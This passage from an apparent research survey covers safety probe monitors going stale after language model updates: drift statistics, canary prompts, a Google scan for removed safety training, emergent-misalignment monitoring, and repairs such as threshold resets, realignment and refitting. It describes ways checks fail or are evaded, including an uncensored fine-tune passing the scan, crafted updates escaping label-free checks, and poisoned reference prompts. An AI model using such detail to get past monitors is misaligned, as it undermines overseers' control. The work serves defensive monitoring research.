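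To get lower error rates, the operator needs more prompts. Put the alarm cut-off z standard deviations above the old average and z standard deviations below the doubled one:

np + z√(np) = 2np − z√(2np)

np = z²(1 + √2)² ≈ 5.8z²

For a 5% chance of error in each direction, z is 1.645 and np, the number of flags expected from an undamaged monitor, is about 16. The operator therefore needs about 1,600 prompts at a 1% target and 16,000 at 0.1%.

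The same reasoning for a halving gives np ≈ 11.7z², exactly twice as many prompts as for a doubling. A monitor that has become too permissive is therefore harder to spot this way than one that raises too many alarms.

| Chance of error in each direction | Doubling, 1% target | Halving, 1% target | Doubling, 0.1% target | Halving, 0.1% target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 1,900 | 9,600 | 19,000 |
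| 5% | 1,600 | 3,200 | 16,000 | 32,000 |
| 1% | 3,200 | 6,300 | 32,000 | 63,000 |

A set of 1,000 prompts is nearly useless for recounting flags when the target rate is 0.1%. The operator would expect one flag at the target rate and two if that rate doubled. Treating two or more flags as a sign of damage would give a false alarm 26% of the time when the rate had not changed, and would miss a true doubling 41% of the time.

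These figures are for fresh prompts. Scoring the same prompts on both models is more sensitive, because a prompt that the monitor flags both times adds no noise. Suppose the monitor flagged ten prompts before the update and 20 after it. With two separate samples of 1,000, a difference this large would occur by chance about one time in ten. If both models were scored on the same 1,000 prompts and the 20 include the original ten, then ten prompts crossed the threshold upwards and none crossed it downwards. Under a sign test, a split this uneven would occur by chance about 0.2% of the time. If four of the original ten had dropped out and 14 others had joined, the figure would be about 3%. This shows only that the update changed the rate on these prompts. The rate in live traffic remains uncertain, because the calibration prompts are only a sample of that traffic.

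The estimated-rate check needs fewer prompts than a count because it uses every score. If the scores are normally distributed, 1,000 of them give an estimate of a 1% rate with a relative error of about 16%, compared with 31% for a count. A count would need almost four times as many prompts to match that. At a 0.1% target rate, the errors would be about 26% for the estimate and 100% for the count. In line with this, Shire and Kim found that with only 200 calibration prompts, the estimated rate distinguished damaged monitors from undamaged ones better than a recount did.

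The estimate assumes that benign scores are normally distributed, but real benign scores usually have a heavier upper tail. Some of the resulting error cancels because the ratio uses the same approximation in its numerator and denominator. However, Shire and Kim used targets of 1% and 5%, and at 0.1% the estimate would depend on scores farther into the tail, where the approximation is probably worse. An operator with a very strict target seems to have no good substitute for a large stock of benign prompts.

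### Checking detection with harmful prompts

The operator can keep a set of labelled harmful prompts and score them again after each update to measure how many the monitor still catches, which benign prompts can't show. For prompt monitors, the old labels stay valid, so this check also needs no new labelling.

An operator can detect a loss of separation with relatively few prompts. With 150 harmful and 150 benign prompts and an AUROC of 0.95, the standard error is about 0.013 by the usual approximation, so a fall of 0.05 is almost four standard errors. The true-positive rate at the threshold is noisier, with a standard error of 5 percentage points if the monitor catches half of 100 harmful prompts.

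The overall true-positive rate can also hide a drop in detection of one kind of harm. If a category makes up a twentieth of the harmful prompts, the monitor could stop detecting it altogether and the overall rate might fall by only a few percentage points. Operators can look for such drops with canary prompts, which are labelled harmful prompts, sorted by category, that they keep secret and use only to check the monitor. Shire and Kim used 47 to 99 of them for each of three categories and raised an alarm if detection in any category fell too far.

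Secrecy matters because a deliberately crafted update can escape label-free checks. Shire and Kim tested canaries on such updates. Among the more strongly altered models, nine had caused the monitor to lose at least 10 percentage points of detection in a category, and the canaries flagged all nine. The canaries gave no false alarms in 603 tests on clean updates, but Shire and Kim had set the alarm level to guarantee that. They also designed the canary check after seeing which updates had escaped the other checks, and no attacker tried to get around it. The tests show that a small set of labelled prompts can reveal lost detection that benign scores don't, but they don't give a detection rate that an operator could rely on.

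The canaries were better at detecting a loss than at measuring it. The estimated loss was within a factor of 1.5 of the loss on the larger evaluation set in only five of the nine cases. This is unsurprising, since 47 prompts and a true-positive rate near one half give a standard error of 7 points.

### Which monitors should an operator test first?

An operator with many monitors and frequent updates may not be able to test every combination at once. Duan trained models to predict how much AUROC each monitor would lose, using only information available before anyone evaluates the updated model. The inputs were of four kinds:

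- basic facts, such as the model, monitoring task, type of update and layer;
- the monitor's performance on the old model, including its AUROC and its detection rate at fixed false-positive rates;
- indicators of likely fragility, such as whether the fine-tuning data concern the same subject as the monitor;
- the geometry of the old activations and probe, such as the distance between the class averages and the size of the probe's weights.

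Averages predict much of the damage in Duan's benchmark, where privacy monitors degraded most and quantisation did little harm. Duan therefore compared the trained predictors with eight lookup tables of averages. The simplest predicted the overall average for every monitor, and the most detailed used the average for the same update, layer, task and model. If a combination was missing from the training data, the table used a broader average.

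In each test, Duan left one group out of training and measured how closely the ranking of predicted losses in that group matched the ranking of actual losses. The scores are Spearman correlations, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than chance.

| Left out of training | Best lookup table | Best trained predictor | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| One update | 0.632 | 0.724 | +0.092 |
| One monitoring task | 0.617 | 0.669 | +0.053 |
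| One model | 0.643 | 0.669 | +0.026 |
| One family of updates | 0.581 | 0.717 | +0.136 |

Duan had defined success as a margin of 0.05 in at least two of the four tests, and the predictor reached that margin in three. In a comparison of the inputs, basic facts alone gave a correlation of 0.669. Adding all the other inputs raised it to 0.703, and the geometry contributed most of the gain. If an operator could test only 30% of the monitors, choosing those with the highest predicted risk would find up to 38 percentage points more of the big drops than choosing by the alternative orderings.

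The tests on new updates are probably somewhat easier than they look. Duan treated merged and separate LoRA adapters as different updates in different families, although their results were almost identical. When one version was left out of the training data, the other stayed in. The predictor's margin was smallest on a new model, where a lookup table did almost as well. The benchmark has only two models, so the predictor had just one to learn from in that test.

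Duan recommends using the predictor to set priorities and says that it must not replace measurement. Its average error was 0.024, nearly half the 0.05 that counts as a big drop. None of its inputs come from the updated model, so it makes the same prediction for any two fine-tunes with the same description, such as adapters trained on the same data with different random seeds, even if one does more damage. It also predicts only changes in AUROC, so it could rate a monitor as low-risk when the monitor's false-positive rate is about to rise fifteenfold.

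### Has the monitor broken, or has the model become less safe?

As with the truth probes of Nutter and colleagues, a shift in scores can mean either that the frozen probe is inaccurate on the updated model or that it correctly registers a change in the model. For prompt monitors, labels only partly resolve this ambiguity. An alarm on a harmless request is wrong however the model has changed, but a falling score on harmful requests could have either cause, because the model may have stopped distinguishing them from harmless ones. Both can also happen at once, as in the harmful fine-tuning that Lee and colleagues studied.

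An operator can check directly whether a monitor has gone stale by testing the model's behaviour, which means generating and grading many answers. Two groups have looked for a quicker sign in the model's activations.

#### Google's test for altered safety training

*Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (Messenger, 2026) describes a Google tool that scans a model in 10 to 40 seconds. It uses 16 pairs of prompts for each of three concepts. In one pair, the prompts are how to build an explosive device at home and how to build a birdhouse at home. The tool finds the direction between the average activations of the two classes and measures how many standard deviations separate the classes along it. A separation above 3.5 passes, and one below 2 counts as critical.

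This test, unlike a frozen monitor, finds a new direction in each model, so a rotation alone shouldn't lower the result. An optional second stage compares the new direction with one stored from a trusted version. To pass, the two directions must have a cosine similarity above 0.8, and the separation must have changed by less than 20%.

Messenger tested 14 models and compared the results with how often each model complied with 20 harmful requests. Four examples show that altered or missing safety training can appear in the activations in very different ways.

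| Model | Separation | Lowest similarity to the original direction | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B base, with no safety training | 0.69 | Not reported | 75% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with its refusal direction removed | 3.33, from 5.67 | 0.30 | 93% |
| Gemma-2-9B chat model with refusals removed by another method | 4.54, from 4.66 | 0.70 | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fine-tuned to be uncensored | 5.45, from 5.67 | Direction preserved | 97% |

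The uncensored fine-tune passed both stages although it complied with nearly everything. The altered Gemma model passed the first stage, but Messenger reports that the second stage catches it because the similarity was below 0.8 at most layers. However, at the layer where separation was largest in the original model, the similarity was 0.83 and the separation had fallen by about 15%, both within the tool's limits. So whether the tool catches this model seems to depend on which layers it compares.

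The test is also imprecise. Messenger held out each of the 14 models in turn, set the thresholds on the other 13, and classified ten of the 14 correctly. Resampling the 16 pairs gave 95% intervals with a median width of 3.4 standard deviations, and 62% of them included the pass mark of 3.5.

Low separation doesn't show that a model lacks the information either. The Llama-3.1-8B base model's separation of 0.69 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.69 if the scores are normally distributed, yet Shire and Kim's probe on the same model reached 0.917. Averaging last-token activations over 16 pairs may be a weaker way to find the difference.

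The similarity limit has a related problem, because ordinary training can turn directions about as far as tampering does. Ordinary training lowered the cosine similarity to about 0.82 in Tsatsos's comparisons and to 0.72 in the smaller OLMo 3 model, both close to or below the tool's limit. A failed comparison is a reason to investigate an update, but it isn't evidence that someone has removed the model's safety training.

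#### Watching a model drift during fine-tuning

In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) tried to recognise dangerous changes during training. Emergent misalignment occurs when narrow fine-tuning, for example on bad medical advice, makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects as well.

One monitor uses seven directions in the original model's activations, one each for honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility, sycophancy and confidence. At each training checkpoint, it runs 115 neutral prompts and measures how far the average activation has moved along each direction. A second model, trained on earlier fine-tuning runs, uses these seven measurements to predict the share of misaligned answers. The monitor raises an alarm if the prediction exceeds 6%.

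On 468 checkpoints from four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the best version missed four of the 217 dangerous checkpoints (1.8%) and falsely flagged 2.0% of the safe ones. The alarm usually came at the same checkpoint as the bad behaviour, so it was more useful as a lower-effort substitute for constant testing than as an early warning.

The pattern of movement in a model's activations was more informative than its size. Nghiem and colleagues fine-tuned each model twice on the same prompts about extreme sports, once with reckless answers and once with safety-conscious ones. In the Llama model, training on the safe answers moved the activations 72% as far as training on the reckless ones, but the predicted misalignment was only 21% as high. In a longer run on harmless Alpaca instructions, an alarm based only on how far the activations moved along the main direction of drift falsely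 flagged about 69% of the checkpoints. An operator therefore can't conclude that a model has become dangerous just because an update moved its activations a long way.

This monitor is also an activation monitor, and it went stale in the same way as the others. Nghiem and colleagues calibrated it on LoRA runs. Under full fine-tuning, it still ranked checkpoints well (AUROC 0.93) but missed about 22% of the dangerous ones at the old alarm level. Just rewording the prompts that define the seven directions raised the miss rate from 1.8% to 8.8% but hardly changed the AUROC.

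The monitor measures change from the model's starting point. After calibration on well-behaved starting models, it never raised an alarm on models that were already misaligned when fine-tuning began. Recalibration didn't restore a reliable balance between misses and false alarms. Nghiem and colleagues use the monitor to decide when to run behavioural tests, and Messenger likewise recommends behavioural tests for models that pass Google's scan.

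## What can be repaired without new labels?

Without new labels, an operator can restore the target false-positive rate by resetting the threshold on benign prompts, and can often recover lost separation between harmful and benign prompts by mapping the updated model's activations back towards the old ones. The operator may need both repairs, because a new threshold doesn't change the AUROC, and realigned activations can still give the wrong false-positive rate at the old threshold.

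Shire and Kim tested both repairs, along with two others that are riskier because they depend on the mix of harmful and benign prompts the operator uses. The table shows the results for the nine first-phase cases. The last column is the false-positive rate after the repair divided by its 1% target, so 1 is ideal.

| Repair | Prompts it needs | What it changes | False-positive rate / target |
|---|---|---|---|
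| Threshold re-set | 1,000 stored benign prompts | Threshold | 0.98–1.02 |
| Threshold re-set | 1,000 fresh benign prompts | Threshold | 0.96–1.02 |
| Quantile transfer | 1,000 prompts of live traffic, 1% harmful | Threshold | 0.98–1.09 |
| Restandardisation | The probe's training prompts, half harmful | Means and standard deviations | 1.01–1.71 |
| Restandardisation | 1,000 prompts of live traffic, 1% harmful | Means and standard deviations | 4.7–24.4 |
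| Realignment, ridge | Stored benign prompts, run through both models | Activations | More than 1.5-fold off in 9 of 9 |
| Realignment, Procrustes | Stored benign prompts, run through both models | Activations | More than 1.5-fold off in 6 of 9 |

### Re-setting the threshold

To reset the threshold, the operator runs the calibration prompts through the updated model, scores them with the old probe and applies the original threshold rule to the new scores. The layer, the standardisation and the probe's weights stay the same. The operator needs the text of the prompts, because their old scores don't reflect how the updated model represents them.

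Fresh prompts worked as well as stored ones, but someone has to establish that the fresh prompts are benign, which is arguably a kind of labelling. The repair also worked when the probe was a small neural network instead of a linear one, bringing the false-positive rate to within a factor of two of the target in all nine cases.

The reset doesn't guarantee the old detection rate. In most cases the true-positive rate was close to or above its original value, but in the update from the Mistral-7B base model to its chat version it fell from 39.6% to 35.1% on Aegis and from 71.3% to 62.6% on WildGuardMix. The frozen monitor had a true-positive rate of 79.1% on Aegis, but with a false-positive rate of 15%.

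The earlier example with normally distributed scores shows how this can happen. If an update raises every score by 0.5, raising the threshold by 0.5 keeps every decision the same. If the benign scores also spread 1.2 times as widely, the threshold has to rise from 2.33 to 3.29 to keep false positives at 1%, and the true-positive rate falls from 75% to 58%. A new threshold can't undo the extra overlap between the two classes. For the same reason, a new threshold in Varshney's artificial data recovered most of the accuracy lost to a shift but little of that lost to a weaker signal.

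A single threshold also works poorly when scores shift unevenly. Suppose again that a tenth of benign traffic belongs to the fine-tune's domain and only its scores rise, by 2 standard deviations. Resetting the threshold on representative prompts moves it to about 3.3 and restores the overall false-positive rate to 1%. But the rate is still almost 10% within the domain and only 0.05% elsewhere. Detection of harmful prompts outside the domain falls from 75% to 38%, even though the update didn't change their scores.

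#### How precise is the new threshold?

The ratios near 1 in the table are averages over many splits of the benign prompts. An operator re-sets the threshold only once, so the new threshold has the same sampling error as the original. With 1,000 prompts and a 1% target, the true false-positive rate could easily be anywhere from about 0.5% to 1.6%.

Berlin (2026), in *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production*, gives a rule for how many benign samples are enough:

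n ≈ 4 / (r²p)

Here p is the target false-positive rate and r is the relative error the operator will accept, at roughly 95% confidence. For a 1% target, keeping the relative error within 50% requires 1,600 samples, within 25% requires 6,400, and within 10% requires 40,000. A 0.1% target requires ten times as many.

Berlin, who works at Cisco, recalibrates the whole range of scores at each release instead of a single threshold. The method sorts the new model's scores on benign inputs, estimates the false-positive rate at each score and converts that rate to a fixed scale, on which 0.3 means a 1% rate, 0.5 means 0.1% and 0.7 means 0.01%. An operator who uses one score for several purposes, such as alerting at a 1% rate and blocking at 0.1%, can then keep the same settings from one release to the next.

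Berlin tested the method on a credit-card fraud detector, using 59,706 legitimate transactions for calibration and 139,315 others for evaluation. The measured rates were 1.02% for the 1% target and 0.1005% for the 0.1% target. The test used a single, unchanged detector, so it shows how precise calibration can be with plenty of data, but not how well the method works after a language model is updated.

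Using more prompts to re-set a threshold doesn't help if they come from the wrong population. Shire and Kim report that the anonymous submission *The base case* also re-set thresholds on benign inputs, and that this restored the false-positive rate only when the inputs came from the population used to validate the original threshold. The operator must also protect the reference prompts from tampering. With ten well-chosen harmful prompts among 1,000, the re-set monitor flagged at most 1.7% of harmful prompts.

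### Recalibration after harmful fine-tuning

Lee and colleagues tried benign-only recalibration on models that had stopped refusing harmful requests after fine-tuning on at most 100 harmful examples. In their cleanest test, they fitted a probe to the original Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with 200 harmful and 200 benign prompts. They then ran 100 other benign prompts through the fine-tuned model and set the threshold at the 95th percentile of the probe's scores, for a 5% false-positive rate. They tested the probe on another 200 prompts of each class.

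Recalibration raised mean balanced accuracy from 0.602 to 0.713 across four layers and three fine-tuning runs, with a 95% interval for the gain of 0.091 to 0.130. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of harmful prompts flagged and the share of benign prompts passed, so guessing gives 0.5. At the shallowest layer, the interval for the gain included zero. The false-positive rate on the test prompts was between 4% and 9%, which implies that the recalibrated probes caught only about half of the harmful prompts on average.

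Recalibration sometimes lowered accuracy. In an earlier test that reused the probe's training prompts, accuracy fell in four of the 12 combinations of layer and run on the Llama model, and in some runs at one layer of Qwen2.5-14B. As a control, Lee and colleagues recalibrated the probe on a harmlessly fine-tuned model, and balanced accuracy fell by 0.5 to 6.3 percentage points at all four layers.

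The likely reason is that the old and new thresholds were chosen by different criteria. Lee and colleagues replaced logistic regression's default threshold, which roughly balances the two kinds of error, with one that fixes the false-positive rate near 5%. If the scores have barely moved, the detections lost can outnumber the false alarms avoided. An operator whose original threshold was already set to a target false-positive rate wouldn't be changing criteria.

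Even a successful recalibration repairs only the monitor. The fine-tuned model still complies with harmful requests, so the operator depends more on the monitor than before fine-tuning.

### Quantile transfer

An operator without trusted benign prompts might use live traffic instead. Quantile transfer takes a sample of unlabelled traffic from before the update and measures the share that scored at or above the threshold on the old model. It then sets the new threshold to flag the same share of traffic after the update.

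This worked about as well as the re-set in Shire and Kim's tests as long as 1% of the traffic was harmful both times. But it makes the monitor flag the same share of traffic, whatever the traffic contains. The monitor in the earlier live-traffic example flagged 1.39% of traffic when 1% was harmful. If 5% of the later traffic is harmful, the monitor still flags only 1.39%, so even if every alarm is correct, it catches at most 1.39/5, or 28%, of the harmful prompts. If 25% is harmful, the limit is 5.6%.

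The measured rates came close to these limits.

| Harmful share after the update | Detection on Aegis | Detection on WildGuardMix |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20.5–22.9% | 31.2% and 32.0% |
| 25% | 3.7–5.0% | 6.1% and 6.6% |

The rates on WildGuardMix are higher because the monitor caught about 70% of harmful prompts before the update, which puts the limits at 34% and 6.8%.

At a 5% harmful share, the false-positive rate also fell, to between 0.12 and 0.31 times its target. An operator who watched only false alarms might mistake this for an improvement, when a surge in attacks had pushed the threshold too high. Setting the threshold too low because harmful traffic has fallen is a milder error. If harmful traffic disappeared, the example's false-positive rate would rise only from 1% to 1.39%.

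### Re-estimating the standardisation statistics

Restandardisation corrects the probe's input. The operator runs a set of prompts through the updated model, computes a new mean mⱼ and standard deviation dⱼ for each activation component, and substitutes them for the old ones. The threshold and the probe's weights w and constant b don't change.

New means move every score by the same amount, so they can correct a common shift but can't change the AUROC. New standard deviations change the relative weight of the components, so they can also change the AUROC. In the seven Aegis updates, re-estimating the means alone gave about 76% of the total improvement, with an interval of 64% to 91%.

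This repair works only if the new prompts have the same mix of classes as the prompts behind the original statistics. Shire and Kim trained their probes on equal numbers of harmful and benign prompts, so the old mean lay halfway between the two class averages, μ_b for benign and μ_h for harmful. In traffic that is 99% benign, the mean lies almost at the benign average. The difference between the two is

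(μ_b + μ_h)/2 − (0.99μ_b + 0.01μ_h) = 0.49(μ_h − μ_b)

The probe subtracts the mean from each activation, so replacing the old mean with the lower one raises every score by 0.49 times the gap between the average harmful and benign scores. If that gap is 2 standard deviations of the benign scores (an AUROC of 0.92 when both score distributions are normal with equal variance), every score rises by 0.98 standard deviations, and a 1% false-positive rate becomes 8.9%. With a gap of 3 standard deviations, it becomes 20%.

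This error would occur even if the model had not changed. The overshoot is also about the size expected. On mostly benign traffic, the false-positive rate was 4.7 to 9.8 times its target on Aegis (AUROC about 0.92) and 22 and 24 times its target on WildGuardMix (AUROC about 0.97). The new standard deviations probably add to the overshoot, because they leave out most of the variation between the classes and so stretch the scores. In eight of the nine cases, restandardising on traffic was worse than doing nothing. Restandardising on purely benign prompts caused the same overshoot.

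When the repair used the probe's own training prompts, half of them harmful, the false-positive rate returned to between 1.01 and 1.71 times its target. In all seven Aegis updates, the remaining error was within the sampling error that the threshold already had on the old model. An operator who has kept those prompts and their labels can therefore use this repair, but resetting the threshold is simpler and brought the rate closer to its target.

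### Realigning the activations

Adjusting the threshold can't help when, after an update, the difference between the classes no longer lines up with the probe's direction. Realignment tries to correct this. The operator runs the same unlabelled prompts through the old and new models, then fits a linear map that brings each new activation as close as possible to the old one for the same prompt. The old probe then scores the mapped activations.

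Let hᵢ be the old activation for prompt i and h′ᵢ the new one, and let h̄ and h̄′ be their averages over the prompts. Ridge regression chooses the matrix A that minimises

Σᵢ ‖(hᵢ − h̄) − A(h′ᵢ − h̄′)‖² + λ‖A‖²

where ‖A‖² is the sum of the squared entries of A. The first term measures how far the mapped activations are from the old ones. The second discourages large entries, which matters because A has 16.8 million of them for a 4,096-component activation and the operator may have only 1,000 prompts. Shire and Kim chose λ by cross-validation.

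Orthogonal Procrustes minimises the same first term but allows only rotations and reflections:

minimise Σᵢ ‖(hᵢ − h̄) − Q(h′ᵢ − h̄′)‖², subject to QᵀQ = I

The exact solution is Q = UVᵀ, where USVᵀ is the singular value decomposition of the matrix Σᵢ (hᵢ − h̄)(h′ᵢ − h̄′)ᵀ. If the update had only rotated every activation by R, and the activations on the prompts spanned every direction, Q would be the inverse of R and the old probe would recover its old scores exactly.

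With either method, the mapped activation is h̄ + A(h′ − h̄′), with Q in place of A for Procrustes. If v is the probe direction in raw activation units, the score depends on the new activation only through (Aᵀv)·h′. The operator can therefore derive a new linear probe from the old one without labels, by storing Aᵀv as the new weight vector and adjusting the constant. Running the monitor then takes almost no extra computation.

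#### Duan's repair experiment

Duan tested realignment on 216 cells, fitting one map for each combination of model, update and layer on prompts not used for evaluation. Duan ranked five options from least to most demanding: leaving the monitor alone, realignment, recalibrating the scores, training a small classifier on a few labels, and fully retraining the probe. Each cell received the least demanding option that recovered at least half of the lost AUROC or raised the AUROC above 0.70.

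Of the 216 cells, 105 had not degraded enough to need repair. Realignment was sufficient in all of the other 111: 51 for privacy, 27 for harmfulness, 24 for high stakes and nine for refusal-compliance.

The criterion is fairly lenient, since a probe that had lost 0.15 of AUROC could pass after regaining only 0.075. But the two monitors with the most repairs recovered much more than the criterion required. The privacy probes had lost 0.13 to 0.15, and the best realigned versions reached 0.853 to 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the update. The harmfulness probes reached 0.954 to 0.958, compared with 0.951.

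Two controls show that the correspondence between old and new activations matters. Duan replaced the fitted map with a random orthogonal one and, separately, fitted the map on shuffled pairs, which matched each prompt's new activation with another prompt's old one. Both controls gave a much worse AUROC than using the frozen probe without a map.

#### Why did realignment fail in Shire and Kim's tests?

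Duan's paper doesn't specify how the map was fitted, so Shire and Kim tried both ridge and Procrustes. They fitted the maps on the stored benign prompts and kept the old probe and threshold. The table shows the number of cases in which the false-positive rate was still off target by more than a factor of 1.5.

| Updates | Ridge | Procrustes |
|---|---|---|
| First phase, mostly base models to chat models | 9 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
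| Second phase, updates on the way to or between chat models | 9 of 9 | 4 of 9 |
| LoRA fine-tunes of Mistral-7B | 9 of 9 | 3 of 9 |

This doesn't contradict Duan's result, because Duan tested whether realignment restored AUROC in probes that had lost it, while Shire and Kim tested whether it restored the false-positive rate at a fixed threshold. Shire and Kim's frozen probes had lost almost no AUROC, and neither the frozen nor the realigned probes were stale by Duan's AUROC criteria. Their tests therefore can't show whether realignment would have repaired a real loss of AUROC.

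A realignment map can preserve the AUROC and still change the error rates at a fixed threshold. In the earlier example with normally distributed scores, suppose realignment leaves the average benign score unchanged but shrinks every score's distance from it to 0.8 of the original. The scores stay in the same order, so the AUROC stays at 0.983. At the old threshold, however, the false-positive rate falls from 1% to 0.18% and the true-positive rate from 75% to 54%.

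Ridge regression tends to cause this kind of shrinkage, because it can't predict the old activations perfectly and its predictions vary less than the real values. Procrustes can't shrink the activations as a whole, which may be why it did better in this comparison. However, Shire and Kim incorrectly predicted how much the two maps would change the spread of the scores, so shrinkage isn't an established explanation. The advantage of Procrustes also depended on the probe. Shire and Kim fitted the maps on a larger set that included harmful prompts, and averaged the results over all layers. Procrustes then came closer to the target in six of seven updates with the weakly regularised probe, but in only two of seven with the probe they had selected.

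After realignment, an operator can deal with the problem by resetting the threshold using the mapped scores of benign prompts. The map would address the lost separation, and the new threshold would address the false-positive rate. Neither paper reports results for this combination, but the threshold rule works the same way on mapped scores as on any others. It would be best to use different prompts for fitting the map and setting the threshold, because a map is usually more accurate on the prompts used to fit it than on new ones.

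A frozen probe that still separates the classes does not need realignment. In the successor models that Tsatsos studied, the safety direction had rotated by up to 35° with almost no fall in AUROC, so the rotation alone was a poor reason to realign. *Fighting the drift* (2026), an anonymous submission cited by Shire and Kim, followed frozen probes through the post-training of OLMo-3 7B and Qwen3-4B. Label-free alignment closed much of the gap between the frozen probes and newly trained ones, but it sometimes levelled off below the new probes or did worse than the frozen ones. An operator should therefore compare the AUROC with and without realignment on stored labelled prompts, and train a new probe if neither version separates the classes well enough.

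## When must the probe be refitted, and is refitting enough?

An operator has to refit the probe when neither the frozen probe nor a realigned one separates harmful from benign prompts well enough on the updated model. Operators also usually refit when the new model's activations have a different number of dimensions, because the old probe can't run on them. Refitting usually restores the lost separation, since most updates move the signal without destroying it. But an accurate probe shows only that the activations contain certain information. The model may not act on that information, and in several experiments a model's behaviour got worse while probes on it stayed accurate.

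### Does the signal survive?

In 42 cells of the benchmark, Duan trained new probes on the updated model's activations. The new probes regained a median of 98.1% of the AUROC that the frozen probes had lost. The privacy monitor's AUROC typically fell by 0.089, so regaining 98.1% of that would leave it less than 0.002 below its original value. Duan reports only the median, so some cells may have recovered much less.

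Shire and Kim fitted new probes across the layers of updated models, in ten comparisons of public checkpoints and six LoRA runs. For each of the 16, they took the median change in AUROC over the layers. The median of these 16 values was +0.002, and four were negative. In the eight comparisons between a base model and its chat version, all the values were positive, with a median of +0.006. This agrees with Tsatsos's finding that chat and distilled models separate the classes slightly better than their base models.

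Shire and Kim also give a rule for telling the two kinds of damage apart. If the new probes' median change in AUROC is a drop of at least 0.02 and more than half of the changes are negative, the update has destroyed some of the signal. If the median change is within 0.01 of zero but the false-positive rate is off target, only the calibration has failed. They recorded the rule after they had the result, so it's a reasonable convention rather than a prediction that the data confirmed.

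### What would a real loss of signal look like?

A poor result from a refitted probe doesn't prove that the signal is gone. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity* (Wehner and Fritz, 2025) reports a low score that probably doesn't reflect a real loss. Wehner and Fritz trained Gemma-3-1B to write less toxic replies using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to prefer one of two replies. New probes fitted to the finished model had an AUROC of only 0.770 when a text classifier had chosen the preferred replies, compared with 0.926 when a single probe had chosen them and 0.992 when ten probes had.

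However, older frozen probes that had played no part in the training still scored 0.866 on the classifier-trained model. Those probes were linear, so a linear probe can find at least that much signal, and the refit must have missed some of it.

A shortage of toxic examples may have contributed. Only 11% of that model's replies were toxic, so a sample of 500, the number used for each original probe, would include about 55 toxic replies. But the models trained with probes didn't give toxic replies much more often, at 14% and 15%. Wehner and Fritz ran each condition once and call their results noisy.

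Before concluding that an update has destroyed a signal, an operator should fit the same kind of probe to the old model with the same number of labels, search all the layers again, and check that the new probe isn't worse than the frozen one. These checks cover only linear probes, so a non-linear probe might still find the signal.

A text-only classifier is also a useful comparison, because a probe that now detects only vocabulary will still have an AUROC above 0.5. In their cleanest test of harmful fine-tuning, Lee and colleagues found AUROCs of 0.824 to 0.942 for the frozen probes across layers and 0.813 for a classifier based on words alone, so the probe at the weakest layer was barely better than the word classifier.

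*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) provides a better candidate for partial loss. Its prompts list several names, each paired with a task, then add distracting text and ask which task belongs to one of the names. Ravulapalli and Chadha followed an OLMo-3 7B model through reinforcement learning on code. The accuracy of a probe fitted to the starting model fell from 0.864 to 0.714. With probes refitted at each checkpoint, it fell to 0.792, so refitting recovered about half of the loss. Ravulapalli and Chadha caution that this doesn't distinguish rotation from loss of information. In a related measurement, the refitted probes showed no clear trend.

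### What does a refit cost?

Refitting the probe takes little compute, so the effort depends mainly on the labels. Labels that describe the input remain valid after an update, so the operator can run the old labelled prompts through the new model, record the activations and fit the probe again. All four of Duan's monitors use labels that describe the input.

Operators have to collect new labels for the model's own conduct, such as whether it refused or lied, because the updated model may behave differently on the same prompts. If it deceives in 2% of test scenarios, an operator who wants 500 deceptive replies has to generate and grade about 25,000. Refitting the probe therefore costs more after an update that makes the model safer. Automatic grading is cheaper, but the probe then learns the grader's mistakes.

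Stored replies are an intermediate case. A label such as "this reply contains instructions for a weapon" stays true, and the new model can process the old reply as if it were its own. But the probe then learns from text that the new model might never produce.

#### How many labels does a new probe need?

*Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (Wu and Wei, 2026) measures how probe error (1 − AUROC) depends on the number of labels and model size. Wu and Wei trained probes on 20 base models with 32 to a million labels each. Existing safety datasets were too small or too easy, so they built six harder ones. Each dataset consists of pairs of examples that differ only in the words that decide the label, such as a true statement and the same statement with a false answer.

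For a model with N billion parameters and a probe with D labels, they fitted

E(N, D) = E(N) + (0.5 − E(N)) · B / (B + D√N), where E(N) = A · N^(−α)

E(N) is the lowest error the probe can reach with any number of labels. B / (B + D√N) is the fraction of the gap between chance and that floor that the probe has yet to close. For the Qwen2.5 models on true and false statements, A is 0.15, α is 0.22 and B is 3,400. With these values, the formula gives the following AUROCs.

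| Model size | 1,000 labels | 10,000 labels | 100,000 labels | Unlimited labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| 7 billion | 0.68 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 72 billion | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.94 |

These numbers are approximate, since the formula missed the measured errors by 0.03 on average and 0.115 at worst. When Wu and Wei fitted each model separately, bringing the error halfway down to its floor took 8,200 labels for the smallest model and 240 for the largest. The task is also deliberately hard. On some public safety datasets, probes come close to their maximum performance with 32 labels.

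The law matters most for updates that change the model's size. If an operator with 10,000 labels replaced a 72-billion-parameter model with a distilled 7-billion-parameter one, the refitted probe's AUROC would fall from 0.92 to 0.86, and even unlimited labels would raise it only to 0.90. Moving to a larger model would increase the refitted probe's AUROC.

The constants differ between model families. Doubling the model's size multiplies the error floor by 0.86 for Qwen2.5, 0.89 for OLMo-3 and 0.76 for Qwen3.5, so an operator who switches families can't reuse the old estimates. Within a family, laws fitted to the smaller models predicted a larger model's error to within 0.05 in 97% of cases.

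The figures above are for a probe that reads every layer and every token. A linear probe on the last token needed fewer labels to approach its own floor, but on Qwen2.5 the larger probe overtook it when labels were plentiful. An operator who has to refit quickly after each update may therefore do better with the linear probe.

A new probe also needs a new threshold, set on benign prompts that were not used to fit it. The new probe may make different individual decisions from the old one even if their AUROCs are the same. Wehner and Fritz fitted ten probes to the same unmodified model, each on a different sample of 500 replies, and their weight vectors had an average cosine similarity of only 0.25.

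### What happens when the monitor is a training target?

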